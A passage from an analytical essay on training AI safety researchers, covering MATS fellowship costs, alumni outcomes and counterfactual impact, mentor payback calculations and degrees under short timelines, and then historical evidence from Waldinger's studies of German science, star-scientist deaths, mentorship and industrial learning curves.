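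The cost per fellow is harder to find. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3.4 million for the sixth and seventh cohorts, and its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists another $2.4 million. The seventh cohort had 77 fellows. If the sixth was the same size, these two grants came to about $37,000 per fellow, and other donors also contributed. The cost has since risen. MATS offers each fellow in the next cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, travel, staff or the extension.

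### Where the alumni went

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, who had finished between about six months and two years earlier. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

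Later figures are similar. When it advertised the summer 2026 program, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. By November, MATS reported 75% on its website for everyone who had finished before 2026. Most alumni seem to stay in the field for at least a year. But the two figures cover different groups, so the drop from 80% to 75% does not measure attrition, and MATS does not publish figures for a single cohort over time.

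Of the respondents in 2024, 68% had published alignment research, though most commonly as posts on the online forum LessWrong. By November 2026 the program's fellows had produced more than 215 research publications. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety organization or research team. One respondent reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another organization, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

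*Where do MATS alumni go?* covers a second survey, which 123 people answered in the third quarter of 2025. Almost three-quarters of respondents from the seventh cohort had published something since the program, compared with just over a third of those from the eighth, which had only just taken place. So even fellows who do publish take some months to do so. According to the analysis, successful alumni are more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound. The employment figures also look unreliable, since 94% of respondents in one group are listed as working for a safety organization and 100% as working for a leading AI company.

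Asked in the same survey how MATS had helped, respondents mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. A fellow who becomes a better researcher adds to the field's research labor, but one who only gets a better résumé may take a job that another capable applicant would have had.

### What would have happened anyway

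MATS chooses people whom mentors expect to do good research, so its alumni would probably do well even if the program taught them nothing. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have come without any stipend. People this motivated might well have found another way into the field.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation expert new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who hadn't taken part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS was one of the most transparent, but its evidence about what would have happened without the programme comes only from asking alumni. In 2024, 78% of respondents told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, a figure that combines two quite different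 answers.

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, runs on only $60,000 to $300,000 a year, but it was the only program in the audit to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who seemed to make great progress there might not have needed it. Kidd suggested that the camp paid for the assessment because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results.

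Ranking other programs by the results they advertise would be a mistake, because each program selects different people and counts different outcomes. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reports 70%, or 58 of 83 people. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

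Thomas-Walters pointed out that a program adds a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have got there without it and her employer would not have found someone equally good for the job. The counterfactual share is the product of these two probabilities, which is 0.09 if each is 0.3 and 0.49 if each is 0.7. None of the 17 programs had published anything on the second probability, and estimating it requires asking employers.

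### When the mentor's hours pay off

These two shares can serve as the low and high cases in the payback formula. Mentoring takes time that the mentor could have spent on her own research. Suppose she spends ten hours choosing a fellow, then mentors the fellow for three hours a week during the main program and one hour a week during a six-month extension, which 75% of fellows take. This comes to about 66 hours per fellow on average, or 0.034 researcher-years. (All the values in this calculation are invented, except the 75% who take the extension and the 75% of alumni in safety work.) A mentor's hour is probably worth more than an average researcher's. If it is worth three times as much, the direct work given up, c, is about 0.1 researcher-years.

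As in the earlier base case, suppose that an alumna in the field produces half as much as an established researcher and that 15% of alumni leave each year. She starts her first job a year after the program begins. Since only 75% of alumni work in AI safety, q is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the yield by a deadline T years away is

p · 2.5 · (1 − e^(−0.15(T − 1)))

researcher-years. This ignores the research that fellows do during the program. Suppose a fellow is a quarter as productive as an established researcher in the first twelve weeks and half as productive during the extension. The average fellow then does 0.27 researcher-years of work before her first job. Only the first of the two probabilities applies to this work, since she isn't yet filling a job that someone else could have had. It therefore adds 0.08 researcher-years in the low case and 0.19 in the high one.

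| | Low counterfactual share (0.09) | High counterfactual share (0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even, counting only later work | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Break-even, also counting work during the program | 1.6 years | 5 months |
| Total yield by year 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Total yield by year 10 | 0.25 | 1.09 |

The work fellows do during the program matters most if the deadline is near. In the low case it makes up more than half of the yield by year three. A program for short timelines should therefore give its fellows useful projects from the start, even if exercises would teach them more.

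The $43,200 for a fellow's stipend and computing belongs in the calculation only if funders could otherwise hire a good researcher with it. At the $200,000 a year from the earlier examples, it would pay for another 0.22 researcher-years. If this is added to the cost, the low case never breaks even, and the high case takes about 1.7 years to do so.

However, the formula omits the value of speed. Kidd described MATS's main goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Someone who joins six months sooner and is half as productive as an established researcher adds 0.25 researcher-years before the deadline, more than twice the time her mentor spends on her. She adds this only if there is an opening for her when she finishes. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by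 more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors also benefited, often naming progress on their own projects. The median mentor thought that research management had given her four extra productive hours, a useful saving if she would otherwise have spent about 66 hours on a fellow.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

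To measure the first probability, Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design. Programs score their applicants and accept those above some line. The last person admitted and the first one rejected are likely to be almost equally good researchers, so if many more people just above the line than just below it are doing full-time AI safety work eighteen months later, the program probably caused the difference. The study could use past cohorts, because programs already have the scores and most people's jobs and publications are public, but it would still need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

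*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) successfully used this design to compare barely admitted and barely rejected applicants at all 35 public universities in Texas. Those barely admitted were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

Some evidence suggests that differences between applicants near the acceptance cutoff are mostly noise. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Mentors only rate people they have accepted, though, so these figures understate how well applications would separate good candidates from bad ones across the whole pool. Thomas-Walters also cited a senior researcher who looked back at his ratings of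 60 junior colleagues. Of the two who turned out best, he had first rated one "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

One cohort is too small for such a study. If the study compared 60 people on each side of the line, and about 65% of them ended up in safety work, it could reliably detect only differences of about 24 percentage points or more. Combining five such cohorts would lower this to about 11 points. Each MATS mentor also ranks applicants separately, so there is no single line, and a study would have to combine many small comparisons, as the Texas one did.

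Rejected applicants can also apply again or join another program. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best option, which is what a funder choosing between programs needs to know, but not what the field would lose if all the programs closed. It would also provide little information about the strongest fellows, who may do most of the valuable research but are the most likely to have succeeded without help.

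Drawing lots among near-equal applicants would be more convincing, because chance alone would decide who got in. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years left before AGI and that every cohort counts, so accepting slightly weaker fellows could do harm. This is a good reason not to draw lots among all the applicants, but a weaker one for the last twenty places if nobody can tell those candidates apart. However, a lottery held in 2027 would not give an eighteen-month result until late 2028 or 2029, whereas programs could start comparing past applicants now.

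### Whether alumni become mentors

Mentoring is a bottleneck even at an hour a week, because few people can choose a good project for a beginner and notice early when it is going wrong, and those people have other work. In winter 2024–25, MATS accepted only 77 fellows after recruiting fewer additional mentors than it had hoped.

The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to MATS, while recent cohorts have had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is a drop from about three fellows per mentor to about one. The mentor shortage may therefore be more a lack of people who can take on several fellows at once than a lack of people willing to mentor.

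Training can keep compounding only if enough fellows eventually become mentors themselves. Suppose each mentor trains m fellows a year, a share a of those who stay in the field become mentors after D years, and everyone leaves at a yearly rate δ. If all new mentors come from the program, their number grows only if

a · m · e^(−δD) > δ

With 15% attrition and a wait of three years, a mentor who trains 1.2 fellows a year needs about 20% of them to become mentors. One who trains three a year needs only about 8%. (The attrition and the wait are again invented.)

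There seems to be no public count of how many MATS alumni have become mentors. The closest substitute is the 10% who co-founded organizations or teams, since founders usually have to supervise people. At least one of these organizations, Apollo Research, now supplies mentors to MATS. But 10% falls between the two thresholds, and some founders may never mentor a newcomer, while other alumni may mentor without founding anything. So it is unclear whether the program replaces the mentors it uses or still depends on people who trained elsewhere.

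Alumni can start mentoring much sooner if they supervise easier projects. SPAR, which runs part-time research projects that typically last three months, accepts MATS fellows as mentors if the project is close to their own research. But the mentoring is probably somewhat worse, since MATS alumni reported getting less from mentors who had little experience or little time.

Fellows also learn from each other, which takes no senior researchers' time. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. A program could therefore grow somewhat faster than its supply of mentors. But its graduates would still have to find work, and the employers and funders MATS interviewed in late 2025 said AI automation was raising the standard for human researchers.

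### Degrees under short timelines

A university degree takes much longer than a fellowship, so choosing one loses more if the deadline comes early. Multiplier considers someone who could start a two-year master's in public policy in January 2027 or go straight into a policy job. Suppose the degree would make her 40% more effective in each year from graduation until the end of 2036. If the deadline is at the end of 2033, the two choices are equal, because five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree.

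The answer changes once the deadline is uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects about 15% of the important decisions about AI to come before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. By enrolling, the student misses the first 15%, but the degree adds 40% of 45%, or 18%, so she gains slightly. Multiplier then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see what to work on. It also cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. With these weights, the degree would have to more than double her effectiveness to be worthwhile.

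Multiplier acknowledges that the weights are crudely adapted from answers to a different survey question, and the result depends on them. If the early years had 1.2 times the weight instead of three times, the two choices would be equal. The 40% is also only an illustration. Someone who needs the degree to get into policy work at all gains far more than that, while someone who already has a good offer may gain nothing.

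A PhD takes longer than a master's, but its students do research along the way. Suppose the deadline has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of m years, and a degree takes d years. During it, the student produces a fraction f of what she would have produced in a job. The chance that she graduates before the deadline is 2^(−d/m), and the degree improves only the work she does after that. It is worthwhile if it raises her later output by more than

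(1 − f) · (2^(d/m) − 1)

The table gives this minimum for a two-year master's with no research and a five-year PhD in which the student is half as productive as she would be in a job. It leaves out attrition, which would raise all the figures.

| Median deadline | Two-year master's | Five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 59% | 109% |
| 5 years | 32% | 50% |
| 11.5 years (Ord's forecast) | 13% | 18% |

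Under Ord's forecast, either degree is worthwhile for anyone who learns much from it. With a median of three years, a PhD is worthwhile only if it more than doubles a student's output, which is a lot to expect if she could already get a research job. A student who does safety research throughout her PhD loses much less than one who spends the first two years on courses, so the choice of supervisor may matter more than the length of the degree.

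MATS's alumni show that a PhD isn't essential. Among the respondents in 2024, 40% had no degree above a bachelor's, 40% had a master's but no PhD, and 20% had a PhD. One alumnus went back to his PhD at Imperial College with an idea from MATS, and another planned to pause hers to join Anthropic. A PhD student can leave if the deadline begins to look close, so she risks less than the full five years. But MATS had already selected these alumni, and most applicants without a PhD don't get in.

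The strongest argument for a PhD may be the shortage of mentors. A university professor can supervise a student without using the time of the few people who mentor AI safety fellows. If the student graduates able to supervise others, she also adds to the labor the field lacks most. With a median deadline of three years, though, she has only about a 31% chance of graduating before it arrives.

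## Lost supervisors and bombed laboratories in German science

A long apprenticeship is worthwhile only if a good supervisor makes a lasting difference to the student. This is hard to measure because the best students tend to go to the best supervisors. The economist Fabian Waldinger avoided this problem by studying German universities after 1933, where students lost their professors for reasons unrelated to the students. He also compared the effect of losing scientists with the effect of losing buildings to bombing in the Second World War.

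### Two sudden losses

In April 1933, two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled people with a Jewish grandparent and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, which included most professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) reports that German universities dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18%) within two years, among them John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Nearly all of them emigrated at once, so they could not keep supervising their students informally.

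The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. When the education minister asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing there without "Jewish influence", he answered that there was "really none any more".

A department's losses depended on its professors' ancestry and politics, not on how promising its students were. Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of Waldinger's work, points out that scientists often did not know whether a colleague had a Jewish grandparent. Most of the dismissed scientists had therefore probably worked on the same terms as everybody else until the Nazis' rise. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a Progress Forum essay that borrows one of Waldinger's titles, adds that dismissals did not correlate with the number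 of ardent Nazis in a department.

The dismissals fell mostly on larger and better departments, so they were not entirely random. Waldinger therefore compared each department with itself before and after 1933 and tested whether outcomes got worse where professors had gone. This works if all the departments would otherwise have changed in parallel, and he checked that their earlier trends were similar.

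Allied bombing was closer to random. Aircrews aimed mainly at cities and industry, and bombing was so inaccurate at the time that it was largely luck whether a bomb destroyed the physics building or the chemistry building next door.

### Students who lost their professors

*Quality Matters* covers all 690 people who received a PhD in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger scored each professor by the citations that his papers from 1925 to 1932 eventually received, divided by eight to give a yearly figure. A department's quality is the average score of its professors. In outline, he estimated

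outcome = a · quality + b · (students per professor) + department effect + year effect + other controls

where a is the effect of interest. He used only the changes in quality that the dismissals caused, which keeps the students' own choice of university from distorting the result.

The next table gives the effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

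| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little over half the average. These students were already a select group, since only about 8% of mathematics students went on to a PhD.

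Students from the ten best departments were twice as likely to become full professors as students from the rest (25% against 12%). This comparison would have been less informative on its own, because the gap reflects both what the departments taught and which students they attracted.

It is less clear how much of the damage came from worse teaching and how much from interruption. PhD students who finished in 1938 had entered university in 1930 on average, so nearly all the affected students had begun their studies before the professors left. Losing a supervisor halfway through a thesis would hurt even if an equally good one arrived a year later. Waldinger's method partly separates the two effects, because in ten departments the dismissed professors had fewer citations than their colleagues, so average quality rose. If interruption explained all the damage, the change in quality would not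 predict how students did. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the worst-affected students were those of highly cited professors, but those professors may also have been the hardest to replace.

The figure for full professors also overstates what the world lost, because when one student misses out on a chair, another usually gets it, as with jobs for fellowship alumni. This affects the citation results less, since an unwritten paper doesn't open a position for someone else to fill.

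### Colleagues who stayed

In a second study, published in 2012, Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. Between 13% and 18% of the scientists in the data lost theirs. Although leading scientists are very good for students, he found that the scientists who stayed did not become less productive when their department lost colleagues, even very good ones.

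The results for students and colleagues are compatible. A student depends on her department for a thesis topic, training and introductions to other researchers. An established professor already has skills and contacts, and many of the people he learns from are at other institutions. The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* gives this explanation and adds that professors' productivity did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. That last claim deserves less weight because the abstract of the published version omits it.

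The study ends in 1938, which leaves only about five years for harm to appear. That is long enough to show whether people had relied on daily help from their colleagues, but it might be too short to show a slow loss of ideas.

### Ten percent of the scientists or ten percent of the buildings

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Only the loss of scientists still reduced output in the long run.

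The gap in total losses grows well beyond the initial four-to-one ratio over time. Suppose the effect of bombing fades evenly over ten years (an invented figure) and the effect of the dismissals doesn't fade at all. The total loss over three years is then 0.6 for scientists and 0.13 for buildings, a ratio of about five. Over thirty years the totals are 6 and 0.25, a ratio of 24. Most of the extra value of scientists over buildings therefore comes in later decades, which don't count if the deadline arrives first.

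Waldinger found that departments suffered much more when they lost star scientists, because stars attract other successful scientists. This helps explain how a loss can outlast the careers of the scientists dismissed. The dismissed mathematicians were 43 on average in 1933, so most would have retired by about 1960. Any harm after then must come from the absence of people they would have trained or recruited. Lower productivity among their remaining colleagues seems to have contributed little to the loss, at least before the war.

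Headcounts also understate the loss of a department's best people, because a star counts the same as an ordinary professor. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18% of the profession but accounted for 47% of its output when papers are weighted by citations.

Waldinger's study measured how long departments took to recover from their losses, so it is better evidence of how hard scientists and laboratories are to replace than of how quickly they depreciate. A laboratory can stand for a century and still be easy to rebuild with money. A scientist's career lasts perhaps forty years, but a department that loses its leading scientists may be unable to attract anyone comparable.

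The German findings are also weak evidence about laboratories with unusual equipment. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarizes a later study of explosions, fires and floods, which found a substantial and persistent fall in output among scientists who lost specialized equipment. Ordinary rooms and benches are easier to replace than an instrument that a team spent years adapting to its own experiments. Much modern science depends more on such equipment than German science did in the 1940s, so the gap between the effects of losing people and losing physical capital may now be smaller.

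The comparison also does not show the return on money spent. Ten percent of a department's scientists and ten percent of its buildings do not cost the same, and Waldinger did not estimate what an equal sum spent on each would have produced.

### When a leading scientist dies

Waldinger's evidence comes from a dictatorship that was persecuting its own scientists, and the persecution might have had many other effects. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) found a more ordinary source of sudden losses in American medical schools. They started with about 10,000 life scientists who had won prizes, received large grants or been highly cited, and identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57.

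These scientists had published with 5,267 other faculty members, about 47 each. Azoulay and his co-authors matched nearly every one of these collaborators with a similar researcher whose eminent co-author was still alive, and compared their output before and after the death. They weighted each paper by how often other papers cite the journal it appeared in. The collaborators' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the scientist who died. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering.

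A 5% loss across 47 co-authors equals the output of about two and a half average co-authors, on top of the star's own lost work. So an eminent scientist can add as much research output as several researchers without formally training anyone.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they could not rule out some other kinds of influence, such as favors from journal editors. The quarter of co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Co-authors at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere, which agrees with Waldinger's result for colleagues who stayed. Co-authors of stars with connections to government grant panels also did no worse than others. Si and Wang (2026) found that high-quality output fell significantly only among partners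 whose thinking was close to that of the scientist who died, judging by what both had published and cited.

*Superstar Extinction* excluded people who were still in training or had only just finished, so it was not a study of mentoring. About 8% of the co-authors had trained under the star years before, and losing the star did not hurt them more than the others. If anything, they did slightly better, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on. We would expect this if training gives students skills that no longer depend on the teacher.

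A star scientist's death may hurt co-authors without hurting the field. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later paper by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, which covered everyone working in the areas where a star had died. The star's collaborators published far fewer articles, but other scientists published 8% more on average. The new articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited and often came from people new to the area. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he was alive.

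Durability has a drawback when nobody is sure which research matters. A respected leader can keep a field productive for decades and also keep it working on her own questions. The course setting that Ord recommended may therefore be harder in a field that grows around a few leading people.

### Mentors and successful students

Larger studies of mentoring cannot rely on sudden losses of supervisors. *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) traced mentors and students among nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared students whose mentors had not yet won a prize but later would with students of mentors who had similar records. The first group were two to four times as likely to achieve distinctions such as a prize of their own or membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. They did best when they worked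 on new topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

This is a careful correlation, but still a correlation. Matching mentors on their records removes differences recorded in databases, but future prizewinners may also be better at spotting talent in interviews, and ambitious students may have noticed them before the prize committees did. Waldinger's smaller study is better evidence that supervision itself matters, while Ma and colleagues show a similar pattern across several modern sciences.

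### Applying this to a small field with little time

The evidence gives good reason to treat supervision and leading researchers as durable capital, since good departments improved their students' whole careers and departments that lost their best people took a very long time to recover. Waldinger told Clarivate that he thought the lessons still applied, at least qualitatively. In *Quality Matters* he argued that German mathematics of the period was organized much like research today, with journals, conferences and similar letters of recommendation.

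But German mathematics was the best in the world, and its students spent about three years on a thesis after four or five years of courses. A newcomer to AI safety may get an hour a week with a mentor for three months, and many mentors are fairly new to research. Waldinger's data don't show how much of the benefit remains when mentors have so much less time and experience. The first few months could provide a disproportionately large share of the benefit if most of it comes from avoiding bad projects, or very little if it comes from years of watching an expert think.

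Losing a leader also differs from adding one. Von Neumann had already proved his worth when his department lost him, but a field that tries to create more leaders has to choose among people whose talent is still uncertain, and most of them will not be as good. The studies also left out what the professors gave up to supervise, which the earlier payback calculations treat as the main loss.

Even a large effect of supervision can come too late. Suppose better supervision takes an extra 0.1 researcher-years of an experienced researcher's time in each of the three years of a thesis, or 0.3 in total. The student's later output rises by half, from 0.5 to 0.75 of an established researcher's, and 15% of such students leave the field each year. (These numbers are invented, though the increase of a half is similar to Waldinger's effects.) The total added output equals the extra supervision time about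 4.3 years after the student begins, and is 3.6 times as large by year ten. If the deadline is in three years, the only benefit before then is any improvement to the thesis.

The benefit from attracting other people could come sooner. A well-known scientist who moves into a small field may bring in several experienced researchers within a year or two, who would not need to write a thesis first. Waldinger's finding about stars makes this plausible, but he measured the output of individual departments. A department can gain a good scientist by hiring her from another university, which leaves the field no larger.

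## Learning by doing in aircraft factories and in research

Unlike supervision and courses, learning by doing takes no time away from research. The most careful measurements of it come from factories, where output is easy to count.

### The 80% curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a study of how the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. Each time the total number built so far doubled, the labor needed fell by about a fifth. Economists call this an experience curve, or a learning curve. If the first aircraft takes C₁ hours, the nth takes

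C(n) = C₁ · n^(−b)

where b depends on how much each doubling saves. If 80% of the hours remain after a doubling, b is −log₂(0.8), or 0.322. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, gives Wright's b as one third, which implies 79%.

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours (an invented figure).

| Aircraft | Hours for this aircraft | Total hours so far |
|---|---|---|
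| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 180,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | 314,000 |
| 8 | 51,200 | 535,000 |

Without any learning, eight aircraft would take 800,000 hours. The savings come quickly at first because the early doublings of output require few aircraft. The hours per aircraft fall by nearly half between the first and the eighth, but they don't fall by that proportion again until the 64th. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes the same pattern further along, where the hundredth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fiftieth.

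A 1967 thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, points out that Wright's hypothesis was about the average labor for all the aircraft built so far. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours and that average falls by a fifth with each doubling of the number built, the eighth aircraft takes about 35,500 hours. If the labor for each individual aircraft falls at that rate instead, the eighth takes 51,200 hours, so a forecast depends on which version is used.

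Building an aircraft is also an investment, because the experience reduces the labor needed for later ones. With the figures in the table, an order for seven aircraft takes 483,000 hours at a factory that has never built one and 435,000 at a factory that has built one before. Building the first aircraft therefore saves 48,800 hours on the next seven, almost half of what it took to build, and the factory also has an aircraft to sell. In the earlier payback formula, the cost c would be zero, because the factory did not stop building aircraft in order to learn. But after eight aircraft, building one more saves only about 8,300 hours on the following seven.

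Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) made this idea part of the theory of economic growth. Arrow treated technical progress as the result of experience. Economists had been treating it as something that happens as time passes, which gave governments nothing to act on. He cited the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose about 2% a year for fifteen years with no new investment.

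Geanakoplos explains that Arrow concluded from psychologists' work that people learn by solving new problems. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?* quotes his view that repeating "essentially the same problem is subject to sharply diminishing returns". Because new machines keep confronting workers with new problems, he measured experience by total investment to date. This is encouraging for research, where most projects differ from the last one, but a curve from a factory making one product may not apply there.

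It is also uncertain how much of the factory curve is learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright proposed three explanations, two of which could also describe ordinary economies of scale. The Boston Consulting Group later told clients that costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of total output, "without limit". Thompson accepts that costs fall as total output grows, but argues that there is too little direct evidence that this happens because organizations learn from experience.

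Output per worker can rise for reasons other than learning. American shipyards built thousands of cargo vessels called Liberty ships during the Second World War, and economists often cite the yards' rapid improvement as an example of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) uses historical records to show that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose largely in step with the amount of equipment per worker. Quality also fell, as ships became more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. Researchers can likewise publish more because they have better computers or because they check their results less carefully, so a count of papers per researcher has the same weaknesses as a measure of learning.

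### How fast factories forget

If experience lasted forever, the total number of ships ever built would be a good measure of a yard's skill. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this on the wartime shipyards and found that it greatly overstated how long learning lasts. The usual way to model forgetting is to let the stock of experience shrink each month before adding the month's output:

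experience this month = λ · experience last month + output this month

Here λ is the share of experience that remains after a month. If λ is 0.75 and output is steady, the stock of experience cannot exceed four months' output, however long the yard has been open.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. When Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, the hours needed to build each aircraft went back up, which the ordinary experience curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39% of its experience each year, or 4% a month.

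The estimates for shipyards vary much more. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by kingcnut, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who gives a loss of 15–25% a month for Argote and colleagues' study and 3–6% for later work by Thompson. The last column of the next table shows how much these losses would matter after a year without production, assuming an 80% curve.

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Experience left after a year | Extra hours per unit |
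|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 15–25% | 3–14% | 87–204% |
| Thompson, ships | 3–6% | 48–69% | 12–27% |
| Benkard, aircraft | 4% | 61% | 17% |

Hidalgo's conclusion that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year holds only at the top of Thompson's range. At 3% a month it would take almost two years. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007), who used better records and allowed for changes in what the yards were building, says that the true rate "may well be zero". *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses data from inside a firm, also finds that missing variables can make forgetting look much faster than it is. The lower figures are therefore more believable, especially since Benkard's estimate is close to them.

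Some of the loss in these studies may come from experienced workers leaving, but individuals also forget. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to take apart and reassemble a mechanical apparatus, then returned up to 114 days later. How much they had learned and how long they had been away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. Quick learners forgot at the same rate as others.

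Forgetting would be a further loss for the idle research team described earlier. Even if nobody quit, a team with Benkard's rate of forgetting and an 80% learning curve would need about 17% more time per project after a year off. Researchers who keep working replace what they forget, so for them forgetting mainly limits how much they can gain from experience.

Argote and colleagues also found that shipyards that opened later started out more productive, so they had learned something from the older yards. Once open, though, yards didn't seem to learn from each other. Researchers publish their findings and probably share more than shipbuilders did, but they rarely write about the failed attempts that taught them what to avoid.

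### Papers per year

If research followed an 80% curve, each paper would take less time than the last. A scientist twenty years into her career would publish about 1.9 times as many papers a year as she did five years in, and her output would keep rising until she retired.

Sharon Levin and Paula Stephan (1991), in *Research Productivity over the Life Cycle*, found by contrast that scientists generally published less as they got older, though particle physicists were an exception. They followed American physicists and earth scientists with PhDs during the 1970s and counted their publications, allowing for lasting differences in ability and motivation.

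Older scientists may publish less without having become less capable. In Levin and Stephan's economic model, scientists publish partly for future pay and reputation, and a scientist has fewer years to benefit from a paper written at 60 than from one written at 35. People working to reduce a risk before a deadline would not lose interest for that reason. Senior scientists may also have less time for research because they run departments and review other people's work.

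Individual careers vary widely around the average. Way and colleagues (2017), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, studied more than two thousand computer science professors in the United States and Canada. They fitted two connected straight lines to each professor's yearly publications, so that the trend could change once. Only about 20% showed the rapid rise and slow decline that people usually expect. Others' output rose steadily, fell from the beginning, or fell and then recovered.

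*Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023) sorted careers into six shapes and found much more regularity. Almost three-quarters of researchers had either increasing output or the familiar rise and fall, and among senior researchers the rise and fall alone accounted for 65%. Many younger researchers' output was still rising, but few senior researchers had kept rising, so most of the younger ones will probably decline too. The two studies covered different people and used different tests for the same shape, which could explain much of the gap between 20% and 65%.

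For most of the deadlines people discuss in AI safety, the early part of a career matters most. Learning by doing could explain the rise in output during those years, but so could researchers gaining students, funding and co-authors. None of these studies counted the hours spent on each paper, which Wright's curve requires.

### Citations per paper

Researchers could also learn to write better papers without writing more of them. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues looked for such improvement in the careers of 2,887 physicists and then in other fields. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years. If physicists improved with practice, their most cited papers should tend to come late among their publications, but a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last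 or any paper in between.

Their model treats a paper's impact as the product of two numbers:

impact = Q · p

The factor p is luck, including how promising the idea turns out to be. It is drawn afresh for each paper. Q is the scientist's own ability to turn an idea into a highly cited paper. A scientist with twice the Q gets twice the citations from an equally lucky idea. Q varied a lot between scientists but stayed about the same throughout each career.

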